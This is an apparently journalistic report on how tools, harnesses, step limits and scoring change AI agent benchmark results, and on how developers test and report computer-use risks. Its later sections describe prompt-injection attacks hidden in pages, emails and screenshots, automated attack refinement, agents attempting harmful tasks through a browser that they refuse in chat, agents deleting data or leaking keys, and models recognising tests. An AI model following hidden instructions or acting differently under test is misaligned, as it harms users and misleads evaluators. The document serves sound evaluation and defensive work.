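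Evaluators are unlikely to run all 32 configurations on a demanding benchmark because of the cost. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduces 108 long desktop tasks, on which one configuration of Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or roughly $7,800 for the whole set. At that price, testing all 32 would cost about $250,000, not counting repeat runs to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

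### Why one test with everything on is not enough

Testers usually take a shortcut and test the model once with every tool switched on, instead of testing each combination. That score is an upper bound on what the model can do with any combination of those tools only if extra tools never lower it and the testers have brought out the model's best work. A model that used its tools perfectly would meet the first condition because it could ignore any tool it didn't need, but a real model may do worse with extra tools.

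Extra tools can hinder a model. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and two Claude models on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a simulated phone. Gemini's and Claude's computer-use tools both included actions that did not suit a phone. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025), the testers removed eight such actions from Gemini's tool, but left 11 in Claude's and instructed Claude not to use them. Gemini scored 69.7%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.1%, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56.0%. Google DeepMind did not report results for Claude with those 11 actions removed, so their effect on its scores is unknown.

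Models can also choose the wrong tool. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, a model could work by clicking through programs or by writing code and commands. XLANG Lab, which created the benchmark, found that GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, programming interfaces and files. It did well on tasks with structured data but worse when a requirement appeared only on the screen. MiniMax M3 switched back and forth most between the two approaches, and 45% of its attempts scored zero, compared with 19% for GPT-5.5. XLANG Lab had only one run per model and treats these patterns as descriptive. MiniMax M3 is also a weaker model overall, so the switching may result from its difficulties rather than cause them.

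Some tools raise a score without improving the skill being tested. If OpenAI had relied on hacking tests that let ChatGPT agent browse the web, a high score could have meant that the agent could hack or that it had found the answers online. In a safety review, overestimating a capability is less dangerous than underestimating it, but it can still lead a company to restrict the wrong thing.

Switching a tool off doesn't always remove the ability. A model with computer use can search the web in a browser without the search tool, and on a desktop it can run code in a terminal without the code-execution tool. Some of the 32 configurations are therefore much the same in practice. In XLANG Lab's analysis, terminal commands made up 24.7% of all actions and mouse clicks 27.4%, so a test labelled "computer use" may measure a good deal of programming.

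### Removing one tool at a time

A better plan is to find the strongest configuration and then repeat the test with one tool removed at a time. With five tools, this takes six runs after testers have found that configuration. A tool's contribution is the score with all the tools minus the score without that tool.

In an invented example, a model completes 60% of a set of tasks with all five tools, 45% without code execution, and 64% without maps. When the other tools are present, code execution raises the score by 15 points and maps lowers it by four. The testers should leave maps out, use the other four tools as the new baseline, and remove each of those in turn.

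Removing one tool at a time can understate the importance of tools that do the same job. Suppose the model completes 58% of the tasks without web search and 57% without computer use. Neither tool looks important, but the model may have searched through the browser on its screen when it lacked the search tool, and relied on the search tool when it lacked computer use. If the testers removed both, the score might fall to 30%. Removing every pair of tools takes another ten runs, for a total of 16, half the number needed to test every combination. Reviewers can reduce the number of runs further by testing only pairs of tools that could plausibly replace each other.

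The CharXiv scores show what even a simple comparison with tools off and on can reveal:

| Model | No tools | With tools | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 83.2% | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84.2% | 84.9% | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 85.2% | 89.4% | +4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.0% | 88.3% | +11.3 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash improved on Gemini 3.5 Flash by one point without tools and by 4.5 points with them. Most of the improvement was in how well the model used tools, so a test without tools would have missed most of the gain. This matters when a company uses an older model's results to justify releasing a newer one. The table doesn't show which tool helped, because it only compares results with and without tools.

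XLANG Lab tested two Claude models with and without a batch tool, which lets the model issue several actions before it looks at the screen again. With the batch tool, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, up from 13.9% without it, but its average progress on a task was 49% either way. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 18.5% to 20.6% on completed tasks and from 49.3% to 54.8% on average progress. Opus 4.7's gain in completed tasks is about five tasks out of 108, and some of it could be due to chance.

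### What the harness changes

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, it published two sets of scores for web tasks. One set came under the heading of each benchmark's official leaderboard. The other came from Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for AI agents. Google reported these results for its own model and for OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent:

| Benchmark | Model | Official leaderboard | Browserbase |
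|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 88.9% | 79.9% |
| WebVoyager | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 87.0% | 61.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 65.7% |
| Online-Mind2Web | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 61.3% (as Operator) | 44.3% |

On WebVoyager, the Gemini model leads by 1.9 points in one column and 18.9 in the other. Developers ran different sets of tasks. Many of WebVoyager's original 643 tasks had gone out of date, such as a request for flights from Chicago to Paris on 17 February 2024. Google DeepMind moved the dates into the future for its own run and dropped tasks that were still impossible, which left 559. Other developers had tested at other times and dropped other tasks. Google DeepMind warns that self-reported scores on this benchmark are hard to compare.

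Browserbase gave each model the same tasks on the same websites on the same day. It ran them in its own browsers, while Google DeepMind had used browsers from another company, Anchor. The tasks, the date and the software all differed between the two evaluations, so the Gemini model's nine-point drop cannot be attributed to any one of them. Human judges decided in both evaluations whether the model had succeeded, so automatic scoring does not explain the drop.

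The two OpenAI scores on Online-Mind2Web are for different systems. Operator, OpenAI's finished product, scored 61.3% with the company's own browser and instructions. Browserbase used its own harness to run the model that developers could call through the API, which scored 44.3%. A safety reviewer would want both scores, because both systems were available to customers.

Giving every model the same harness makes a comparison fairer, but it may not produce each model's best performance. In Browserbase's runs on Online-Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.0% and the older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 61.0%. On the OSWorld desktop benchmark, the newer model had the higher self-reported score, 61.4% compared with 42.2%. Sonnet 4.5 may have been worse at the web tasks, or the shared harness may have suited Sonnet 4 better.

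### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The harness can matter even more on a test without outside tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives results for OpenAI's newest model under two harnesses. The best score was 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

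The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. The model keeps only the notes it writes from turn to turn. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between turns, and when the record gets too long, it condenses the record (OpenAI calls this compaction) instead of discarding the oldest part.

The two headline scores also use different reasoning settings. The 62.7% comes from the "max" setting and the 99.9% from "high". A comparison at the same setting gives a clearer picture:

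| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

In the Standard harness, the reasoning setting changed the score by up to 45 points. In the Provider Adapter it made little difference, although scores this close to 100% leave little room for variation. The higher-scoring Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. At "max", the complete run cost about $17,300, compared with $26,100 in the Standard harness.

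OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the likely cause in July. Its researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had done well at other games, did so badly at the benchmark's games. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

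OpenAI had an interest in this result, because the post recommends that testers use the company's API with these settings. But ARC Prize also found a large effect in its later runs with Astra, and it now reports both kinds of score. It says the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it.

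The second question matters more in a review of dangerous abilities, because an attacker has no reason to use a neutral harness when they can buy a better one.

Mixing the two kinds of score can mislead even careful readers. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not name the harness in the sentence that gives the 99.9% score. Many reports then compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The technology news site TNW admitted making this comparison in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The comparable score for GPT-6 Astra is 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over 7.8%.

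ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, which gave it a sandbox (an isolated space on a computer) for running its own code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

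### Steps, tokens and attempts

A limit on the number of steps can also decide which model looks stronger. A step is one round of the loop in which the model sees the screen and acts. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) collects results at three limits. Yutori sells a competing model, but the figures here come from the benchmark's official list and measure average progress on each task:

| Model | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
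|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (batches its actions) | 46.7% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (one action per step) | 20.3% | 39.8% | 49.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are nearly equal with a limit of 500 steps, but a tester who stopped at 150 would conclude that GPT-5.5 was more than twice as good. GPT-5.5 always groups its actions and needed 95 steps per task on average, while Claude took 318 when it had to act one step at a time. The 150-step limit cut Claude off in the middle of its work. To find out whether a limit is lowering a model's score, testers can raise the limit until the score stops rising.

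Extra computation can affect partial progress and task completion differently. In XLANG Lab's runs, GPT-5.5 used about 37,000 output tokens per task and Claude Opus 4.8 used about 225,000, or six times as many. The Claude model made only about five points more progress on the average task, but it finished 20.6% of tasks, compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.5. Because the models are different, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using more tokens.

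The number of attempts also affects results in tests of dangerous abilities. GPT-5.4, for example, solved 88% of professional-level hacking challenges when given 12 attempts at each. If all the challenges were equally hard and the attempts independent, a success rate of 16% per attempt would produce that result, because 1 − 0.84¹² is about 0.88. Real challenges differ in difficulty, which would make the average success rate on a single attempt higher than 16%. The 12-attempt rate roughly applies to an attacker who can retry unnoticed, while the single-attempt rate is more relevant to one whom a defender would lock out after one failure.

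### Three benchmarks named OSWorld

In July 2026, Google reported a score of 83.0% for Gemini 3.6 Flash on OSWorld-Verified, and in August it reported 33.8% on OSWorld 2.0. The two tests share a name and a software platform but have different tasks and scoring, so the lower score does not mean the model became worse.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes the original OSWorld as having 369 tasks on Ubuntu, Windows and macOS. The median task takes a person about two minutes. The eight tasks that involve Google Drive sometimes fail to load, so XLANG Lab's website for the benchmark, *OSWorld*, lets testers skip them and run the other 361.

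Excluding the eight Google Drive tasks can raise a score by almost two points. An agent that completes 300 tasks but fails those eight scores 81.3% out of 369 and 83.1% out of 361. Gemini 3.6 Flash leads Claude Sonnet 5 by about the same margin on OSWorld-Verified, 83.0% to 81.2%. Nothing indicates that Google and Anthropic counted differently, but a lead this small doesn't mean much without details of how each score was produced.

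OSWorld-Verified is a corrected version of the OSWorld benchmark and keeps its short tasks. By mid-2026, the best models were completing about 80% of them.

OSWorld 2.0, published in June 2026, has 108 new tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's instructions, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges, and recovering an employee's details from an older report. A new email can arrive while the agent is working and change what it has to do. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is simulated by another AI model with a limited set of facts.

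XLANG Lab scores each task against about 27 checkpoints on average. From these it calculates two results for the whole benchmark, which *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper about an agent tested on it, writes out as formulas. If each task i has a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, and there are N tasks:

- Partial = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N
- Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

The binary score can't be higher than the partial score, and it can be far lower. An agent that gets 80% of the way through every task has a partial score of 80% and a binary score of 0%. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% and a binary score of 20.6%.

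Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), lists the 33.8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash but does not specify whether it is a partial score. Yutori and Agentpedia (2026), a guide for developers, both list it as partial. Agentpedia cites Google's account of its methods and adds that Google averaged three runs. The older OSWorld-Verified score counts finished tasks instead.

The drop from 83.0% to 33.8% therefore understates how much harder the new test is. In XLANG Lab's results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a partial score of 41.5% and finished 8.3% of tasks, while MiniMax M3 had a partial score of 22.3% and finished 4.6%. If Gemini 3.6 Flash follows the same pattern, it finished about 5% to 8% of the long tasks, compared with 83% of the short ones. This estimate is rough because models differ in how often they finish the tasks they make progress on.

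The change of benchmark breaks Google's own series:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified (finished tasks) | OSWorld 2.0 (partial score) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.1% | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.4% | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.0% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 47.9%, later 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 59.0% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash is the only model in the table with both scores, and one model is not enough to convert one scale into the other. The figures therefore don't show how much better Gemini 3.8 Flash is at computer use than Gemini 3.5 Flash. To measure the difference, Google would have to run the older model on the newer test.

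Google also gave two scores for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The August card lists 47.9%. In September, Google's table for its next model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, listed 50.6% for the older model, with a note that Google had enabled the batch tool. *Google's official benchmarks and reproduction boundaries* (2026), by the browser company Tabbit, reproduces that table. The August card doesn't mention the batch tool, so the extra 2.7 points may come from the tool rather than from a change in the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 8.4 points above the September figure and 11.1 points above the August one.

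Other testers have varied the setup further. *RSIAgent* reports results on 82 tasks that work offline, using an August version of the benchmark. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a paper about a new harness, used all 108 tasks from the June version. It also used Qwen 3.7-Plus as the agent, the simulated user and the judge, whereas XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and user. AI models decide only 11.53% of the total score, which limits how much a lenient judge can raise it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts the binary score, while Yutori ranks models by the partial score, so a reader could easily find two very different but correct scores for the same run.

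The choice between partial and binary scores can change which model ranks first. The software company Cua tested models on 25 expert tasks in KiCad, a program for designing circuit boards, with a limit of 200 steps. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average score but finished five tasks, one fewer than the agent that finished the most. Cua ran Gemini 3.5 Flash with Google's official computer-use tool and two older Gemini models with a different agent harness, so the comparison between generations also reflects that change. Cua said Google had not enabled the official tool for the older models, but Google's changelog dates the tool for one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, to January 2026.

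For a safety review, the partial score is often the better warning. A binary score of 5% can suggest that a model is harmless at long tasks, even if it regularly gets a third of the way. A person or a somewhat better model could finish the rest. The binary score is more useful for judging what an agent can do on its own.

### Drawing out dangerous abilities

Most of the comparisons above use games, web errands and office work, so they cannot show how much a better harness would change a score for hacking or weapons knowledge. They do show how easily competent testers can miss what a model can do. OpenAI wrote that the ARC-AGI-3 case was not the first time it had traced a surprisingly low score to a generic harness that threw away the model's reasoning. Such a mistake makes the ranking unfair in an ordinary benchmark, but in a test for severe risks it could lead a developer to release a dangerous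 model without enough protection.

Operator did poorly at creating a Bitcoin wallet, one of the tasks in a test of dangerous abilities. GPT-4o, the model behind Operator, did far better with other tools, so a reviewer who saw only Operator's results would have underestimated the model.

The people who run a test can matter as much as the tools. Before it released Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google DeepMind had experts try to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some drew out accurate and usable information for every stage of both scenarios tested. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached its alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level, because the average scores across the experts were modest and the model needed explicit guidance from an expert for some details.

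The need for guidance is a real limit if the likely attacker is a novice, but less of one if someone who knows the subject can write the guidance down and pass it on. The experts' average result is weaker evidence of a limit, because elicitation is meant to find the most a model can do, and the best expert's result is closer to that. Google DeepMind published enough for readers to see that its testers disagreed, which a single score would have hidden.

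In the same card, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its tests of harmful manipulation may not have revealed everything the model can do. It also reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash can often tell when it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave differently during it, so a low score could be less reassuring than it looks.

Safety measurements, such as how often an attack on an agent succeeds, also depend on the tools, the harness and the number of tries.

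### Keeping tests contained

Testing a model with tools switched on is more dangerous than testing one that only writes text, because a model that controls a browser or a terminal can act on whatever its machine can reach. In some 2026 evaluations, models reached real systems outside the test. Testers therefore need to contain the model before they try to bring out its strongest performance, especially when they have switched off its refusals.

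Benchmarks differ in how exposed they are to the live web. WebVoyager sends agents to live websites, while OSWorld 2.0 uses its own copies of 31 online services, including email, banking and team chat. XLANG Lab built the copies mainly to keep the pages unchanged and to avoid blocks on automated visitors, but they also keep agents' mistakes away from real accounts. In one run, an agent uploaded files to a copy of a code-sharing site without noticing that the project contained a secret access key. On a public site, a stranger could have used the key.

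Using copied websites does not cut the test machine off from the internet. XLANG Lab's agents could still browse the open web, and the group routed their traffic through an ordinary home internet connection. The 82-task offline version is stricter. For tests of hacking or replication, a safer setup combines an isolated virtual machine, a network that blocks every address except those the test needs, fake accounts and money, and a monitor outside the model's reach that can stop the run. Testers should also check that these barriers work before the run, since telling the model to stay inside the test does not prevent it from leaving.

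Some testers now report on containment as well as scores. ARC Prize found no sign that Astra had tried to break out of the sandbox where it ran its code. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash could not get around the restrictions in its tests. Both findings apply only to the models and barriers tested, so a stronger model or a different harness would need a new check.

Containment also limits what the tools can do. Google sensibly kept Gemini 2.5 Pro offline in its AI research tests, but the score doesn't measure how the model would do with internet access. Testers can restore some of the tools' usefulness by copying the necessary websites, documents and software into the closed network, and they can publish a list of what they left out.

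## Testing the risks of a model that acts on a screen

An agent can do well on every benchmark described so far and still be unsafe to use. While booking the right flight, it may obey an instruction that a stranger has hidden on the airline's page, or cancel another booking by mistake. It may also help a user pay with a stolen card.

Indirect prompt injection and deliberate misuse need separate tests because the user plays a different role in each. In an indirect prompt injection the user is the victim, so asking them to confirm an action gives them a chance to stop the attack, but the same request doesn't stop a user who has bad intentions. In its 2025 model card for the separate computer-use model, Google put prompt injection under deliberate misuse, which works for a list of threats but not for testing.

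### Hidden instructions

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test built around a malicious email. Applied to the travel agent from the first section, the method would run like this:

1. Testers pick a goal for the attacker, such as getting the traveller's passport number sent to an outside address.
2. They hide an instruction to that effect in something the agent will open during an ordinary task.
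3. An automated attacker rewrites the instruction over and over, using the model's responses to improve it.
4. Testers try the resulting attacks in many different conversations, because a real attacker doesn't know what the user and the agent have already said. They count how often the attacker's goal is reached.

Tree of Attacks with Pruning is a method for attacking a model without knowing how it works. It generates candidate attacks, tests them, drops the failures and develops the promising ones. SecurityWeek, reporting on Google DeepMind's work on training models against attacks, said the method succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 in an email scenario. Google built its separate computer-use model on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the email scenario did not test screen control.

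Testing with a fixed list of old attacks would probably have made the model look more secure, since a model can learn to resist attacks it has seen. Training on known attacks can make a model harder to attack without making it noticeably worse at other work. But nobody can list every possible attack in advance, so resisting known attacks doesn't show that the model will resist new ones.

Testers also have to define failure. They could count any run in which the agent starts to follow the hidden instruction, or only those in which it completes the attacker's goal. A still stricter definition requires that the user not notice. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, used this last idea in a public competition where attackers tried to hijack the agent without the user finding out. It released the results in March 2026. A stricter definition gives a lower attack success rate for the same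 model, so two rates are comparable only if the testers counted the same thing.

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people in a competition made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that every model failed at least once. Each model faced an average of about 21,000 attacks, so one that resisted 99.9% of them would still have failed about 21 times. Knowing that every model failed at least once therefore shows that none was immune, but does not distinguish a fairly robust model from a weak one.

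The paper on the competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI. It has none from Google, although Google later cited Gray Swan's measurements for one of its models.

### What the developers publish

Developers report these tests differently. VentureBeat credited Anthropic with publishing attack success rates for four kinds of agent setting. In the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI gave scores on prompt-injection benchmarks but did not break them down by setting or show what happens when an attacker keeps trying. For Gemini 3, Google claimed "increased resistance to prompt injections" and compared the model with its predecessors without giving an absolute rate. Without an absolute rate, a claim that attacks succeed half as often could mean a fall from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%.

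Reporting attack success rates separately for each setting matters more once computer use is part of a general model, because the same model may read code in one product, emails in another and screenshots in a third. Suppose testers make 900 attacks through text and 100 through screenshots, and 1% of the text attacks and 20% of the screenshot attacks succeed. The overall success rate is 2.9% (29 of 1,000), which would badly mislead a customer who wants the model to operate a desktop.

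In a screenshot, a hidden instruction arrives as part of an image, alongside buttons, adverts and other people's messages. The model has to work out which words belong to the user's task and which come from someone else. Tests that hide text in a tool's output don't fully cover this problem. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 includes tests of hidden instructions in tool output, and a reader would want to know how many of those outputs were screenshots.

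### Why one success rate misleads

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a success rate of 1%, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Other rates grow in the same way:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
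|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.7% | 6.8% | 50.5% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 26.3% | 95.2% | over 99.9% |

Two of these rates match reported results. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report, says Google's newest large model followed injected instructions in 0.7% of cases. The 3% comes from an earlier month-long contest in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules. According to the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, participants made more than 2 million attempts, caused about 60,000 violations, and succeeded against every agent. Neither figure measures screen control specifically, and the tests behind them differ too much to rank the two rates.

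Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. If a model fails every time on one scenario and never on the other 99, its average failure rate is 1%, but an attacker who repeats one of the safe scenarios 100 times will never succeed. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. According to the talk, between 15% and 50% of successful attacks also worked on other models, depending on the model, so an attacker can develop an attack on one agent and use it on another.

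An attacker can also succeed by targeting many users once instead of one user repeatedly. If 10,000 users' agents open a page with a hidden instruction and each has a 1% chance of following it, about 100 users will be affected on average, even if the agents' failures are correlated. A 1% rate can therefore be tolerable for a company whose agent visits three trusted websites but unacceptable for a consumer product whose agent browses the open web.

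A report of a perfect score should also say how many attacks were tested. If a model resists all of 300 independent attacks, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate would resist all 300 about 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 attacks without a failure. The most useful report would give, for each setting, the success rate after one, ten and 100 tries by an attacker who can adapt.

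### Mistakes nobody intended

An agent can also do damage when no one intends harm. In the 2025 card, Google warned that its model could misread the user's goal or the page, click the wrong button or fill in the wrong form. Google listed irreversible actions and leaked data among the consequences.

Evaluators give the agent ordinary tasks on copied websites, then compare the state of the accounts with what the user asked for. They need to check for unrequested changes as well as whether the task was finished, because an agent might find the right receipt but delete ten others.

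Ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to these risks. A score based on finished tasks treats an agent that gives up halfway through an expense claim the same as one that sends the claim to the wrong person. An agent can also cause harm while completing its task. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, the agent that uploaded a secret access key could have completed the upload it was asked for. Testers should record harm separately from task completion and grade it by whether the user could undo it.

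The main safeguard against mistakes is for the agent to stop and check with the user, so evaluators also test whether it asks when it should and avoids asking when it doesn't need to. In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 50 need approval. It asks before 45 of those 50 and also before 95 harmless actions. It has failed to ask about 10% of the actions that needed approval, and 68% of its questions were unnecessary. A user who gets that many unnecessary questions may soon approve everything without reading it.

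The sample instructions in Google's developer guide require the agent to fill in the form or write the message, then stop just before the click that sends it. Stopping earlier wastes the user's time and leaves nothing concrete to approve, and stopping after the click is too late. The instructions also require the agent to stop before logging in to an account, downloading a file or opening saved passwords. Some of these actions are reversible, so a tester needs the developer's policy to know which pauses are correct.

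The wording of the approval question also matters. Google's newer models attach a short explanation to each action, which helps a user who is following along. But the model writes the explanation, so if it has misread the page or is following a hidden instruction, the explanation can be wrong too. A realistic test would ask people the approval question and measure how many bad actions they approve.

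OpenAI tests how GPT-5.4 handles confirmation and whether it deletes things by accident. Google's model cards for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash give no rate for either. In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google assesses a related problem, "overreach", alongside cheating as part of the model's alignment.

### Harmful requests in chat and in a browser

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with fraud, harassment and many other harms. Studies of browser agents in 2024 found that models sometimes refused a harmful task in conversation but attempted it through a browser. Those models are now out of date, so developers have to measure this gap again in current ones.

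There are good reasons to expect a model to refuse harmful requests less reliably when it acts on a screen than when it chats. In chat, the harmful answer appears right beside the request. An agent gets the request once and then produces dozens of clicks and keystrokes, each of which looks much like those in an honest task. Posting a fake review, for example, takes the same text box and button as posting a real one. The long record of screenshots may also lead the model to give the original request less weight. Training that consists mostly of conversations gives the model little practice in recognising harm in this form.

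The clearest test uses pairs. Testers make the same request to the same model twice, once as a chat message and once as a task in a browser with fake websites. Suppose they do this with 100 harmful requests and get these invented results:

| | Refuses in browser | Attempts it in browser |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses in chat | 70 | 20 |
| Answers in chat | 3 | 7 |

The model refuses 90% of the requests in chat and 73% in the browser. The 20 requests in the upper right are the most informative because the model evidently identified them as harmful in chat. More refusal training on harmful topics might not help with these requests. The developer would need training examples in which the model refuses during a task on a screen.

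Evaluators should count an attempt at a harmful task as a safety failure even if the agent doesn't complete it. An agent that tries to open a fraudulent account but gets stuck on the form has not refused, and the next version may complete it. Evaluators should also test harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Otherwise, an agent that refuses to post any review, even a genuine one, would get a perfect score.

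Google relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro's ethics and safety evaluations for its separate computer-use model, so it assumed that at least some of the results carried over. It also had specialists attack the computer-use model and reviewed it before release, but it didn't publish a comparison of the two models' refusals.

Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google's automated measure of unsafe text answers improved by 0.4 percentage points, but the multilingual version got worse by 5.4 points. Google's reviewers found that most of the flagged answers were false alarms or not serious. Still, if the safety of a model's answers can change with the language of the request, it could also change when the model responds with clicks instead of text.

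Asking users to confirm an action doesn't stop those who want to cause harm, so the developer needs checks that users can't override, such as blocking certain actions and websites or limiting who may use the tool.

### Google's reporting before and after the merger

The separate model's card had a section in which Google described the risks of computer use, the training against them and the checks on each action. Google gave no rates, so customers couldn't learn even from this card how often a prompt injection succeeded or a confirmation failed to appear.

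The May 2026 card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no such section. Its safety table compares the model with Gemini 3 Flash on five automated measures:

| Measure | Change from Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to text | −3.9% |
| Unsafe answers in several languages | −2.6% |
| Unsafe answers to images | 0% |
| Tone of refusals | +8.9% |
| Unjustified refusals | +0.8% |

None of these measures involves operating a screen. The image test comes closest, but it covers only what the model writes about a picture. Google DeepMind refers readers to the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card for risks and mitigations.

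Google did not update the Gemini 3.5 Flash model card to add a computer-use measure when it released the tool on 24 June. In November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list of the company's cards, still gave 19 May as that card's last update. Google last updated the card for the earlier preview, Gemini 3 Flash, on 17 December 2025, about six weeks before it added the computer-use tool to that model. The only card on the list devoted to computer use is from October 2025.

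Quiros gave no results for the adversarial training he announced in June. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* noted at the time that no published research or attack tests supported the claim.

Google has published more since then, but unevenly. In September, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* claimed "a significant leap in prompt injection robustness as measured by Gray Swan", an outside company, but gave no figure. The model's card has the same five kinds of safety measure as the May card and nothing on prompt injection.

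The largest change came with Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach on 13 October, and the company also published a technical account, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi counted 217 pages in the report, compared with 14 in the model card. He called the model's resistance to prompt injection "world class", but complained that he often could not tell what a score meant. He also accused Google of switching between earlier models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead.

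Punto Informatico reported an absolute rate of 0.7% for Argon, which is more useful than a claim of improvement, but the figure came without a description of the test. Before applying it to an agent that operates a desktop, a customer would need to know whether the attacks appeared in screenshots, how hard the attackers tried and which safeguards were on. The figure also doesn't cover Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model Google made its training claim about in June.

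After the merger, the model cards no longer described the risks of computer use. Google had not published rates for the separate model, so the merger did not make the measurements worse. When computer use had its own model, Google had to write a card about it. With a general model, Google can report everything on its standard list of measures without discussing computer use.

### Which safeguards are on

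Google's announcements and its technical guide use words such as "optional" in ways that can confuse customers. The table compares the separate model with the current general models.

| Safeguard | Separate model, October 2025 | Current general models |
|---|---|---|
| Training against the main risks | Built in | Built in, with training against prompt injection announced for Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Google's check of each proposed action | On | On, but developers can disable some policies |
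| Putting the question to a person | Developer's software must do it | Developer's software must do it |
| Scan of screenshots for hidden instructions, with automatic stop | Not mentioned at launch | Off until the developer enables it |
| Blocking of known dangerous websites | On | Google advises developers to set their own lists |
| Isolated machine and detailed logs | Developer's job | Developer's job |

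The entry for dangerous websites is based on what Google has written. The company may still block such sites for its newer models without saying so in the guide.

Google apparently produces requests for confirmation by default, and the developer's software only has to show them to the user. The Next Web correctly reported that the automatic stop was off by default, but it said the same of confirmation, and Quiros called confirmation an optional safeguard.

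Even disabling a policy doesn't always stop the requests. On 25 June, the day after the launch, Google added a note that applications must still be ready to handle them, according to Tech Dev Notes. It also renamed the setting that day from "safety policy overrides" to "disabled safety policies", which describes its effect more plainly.

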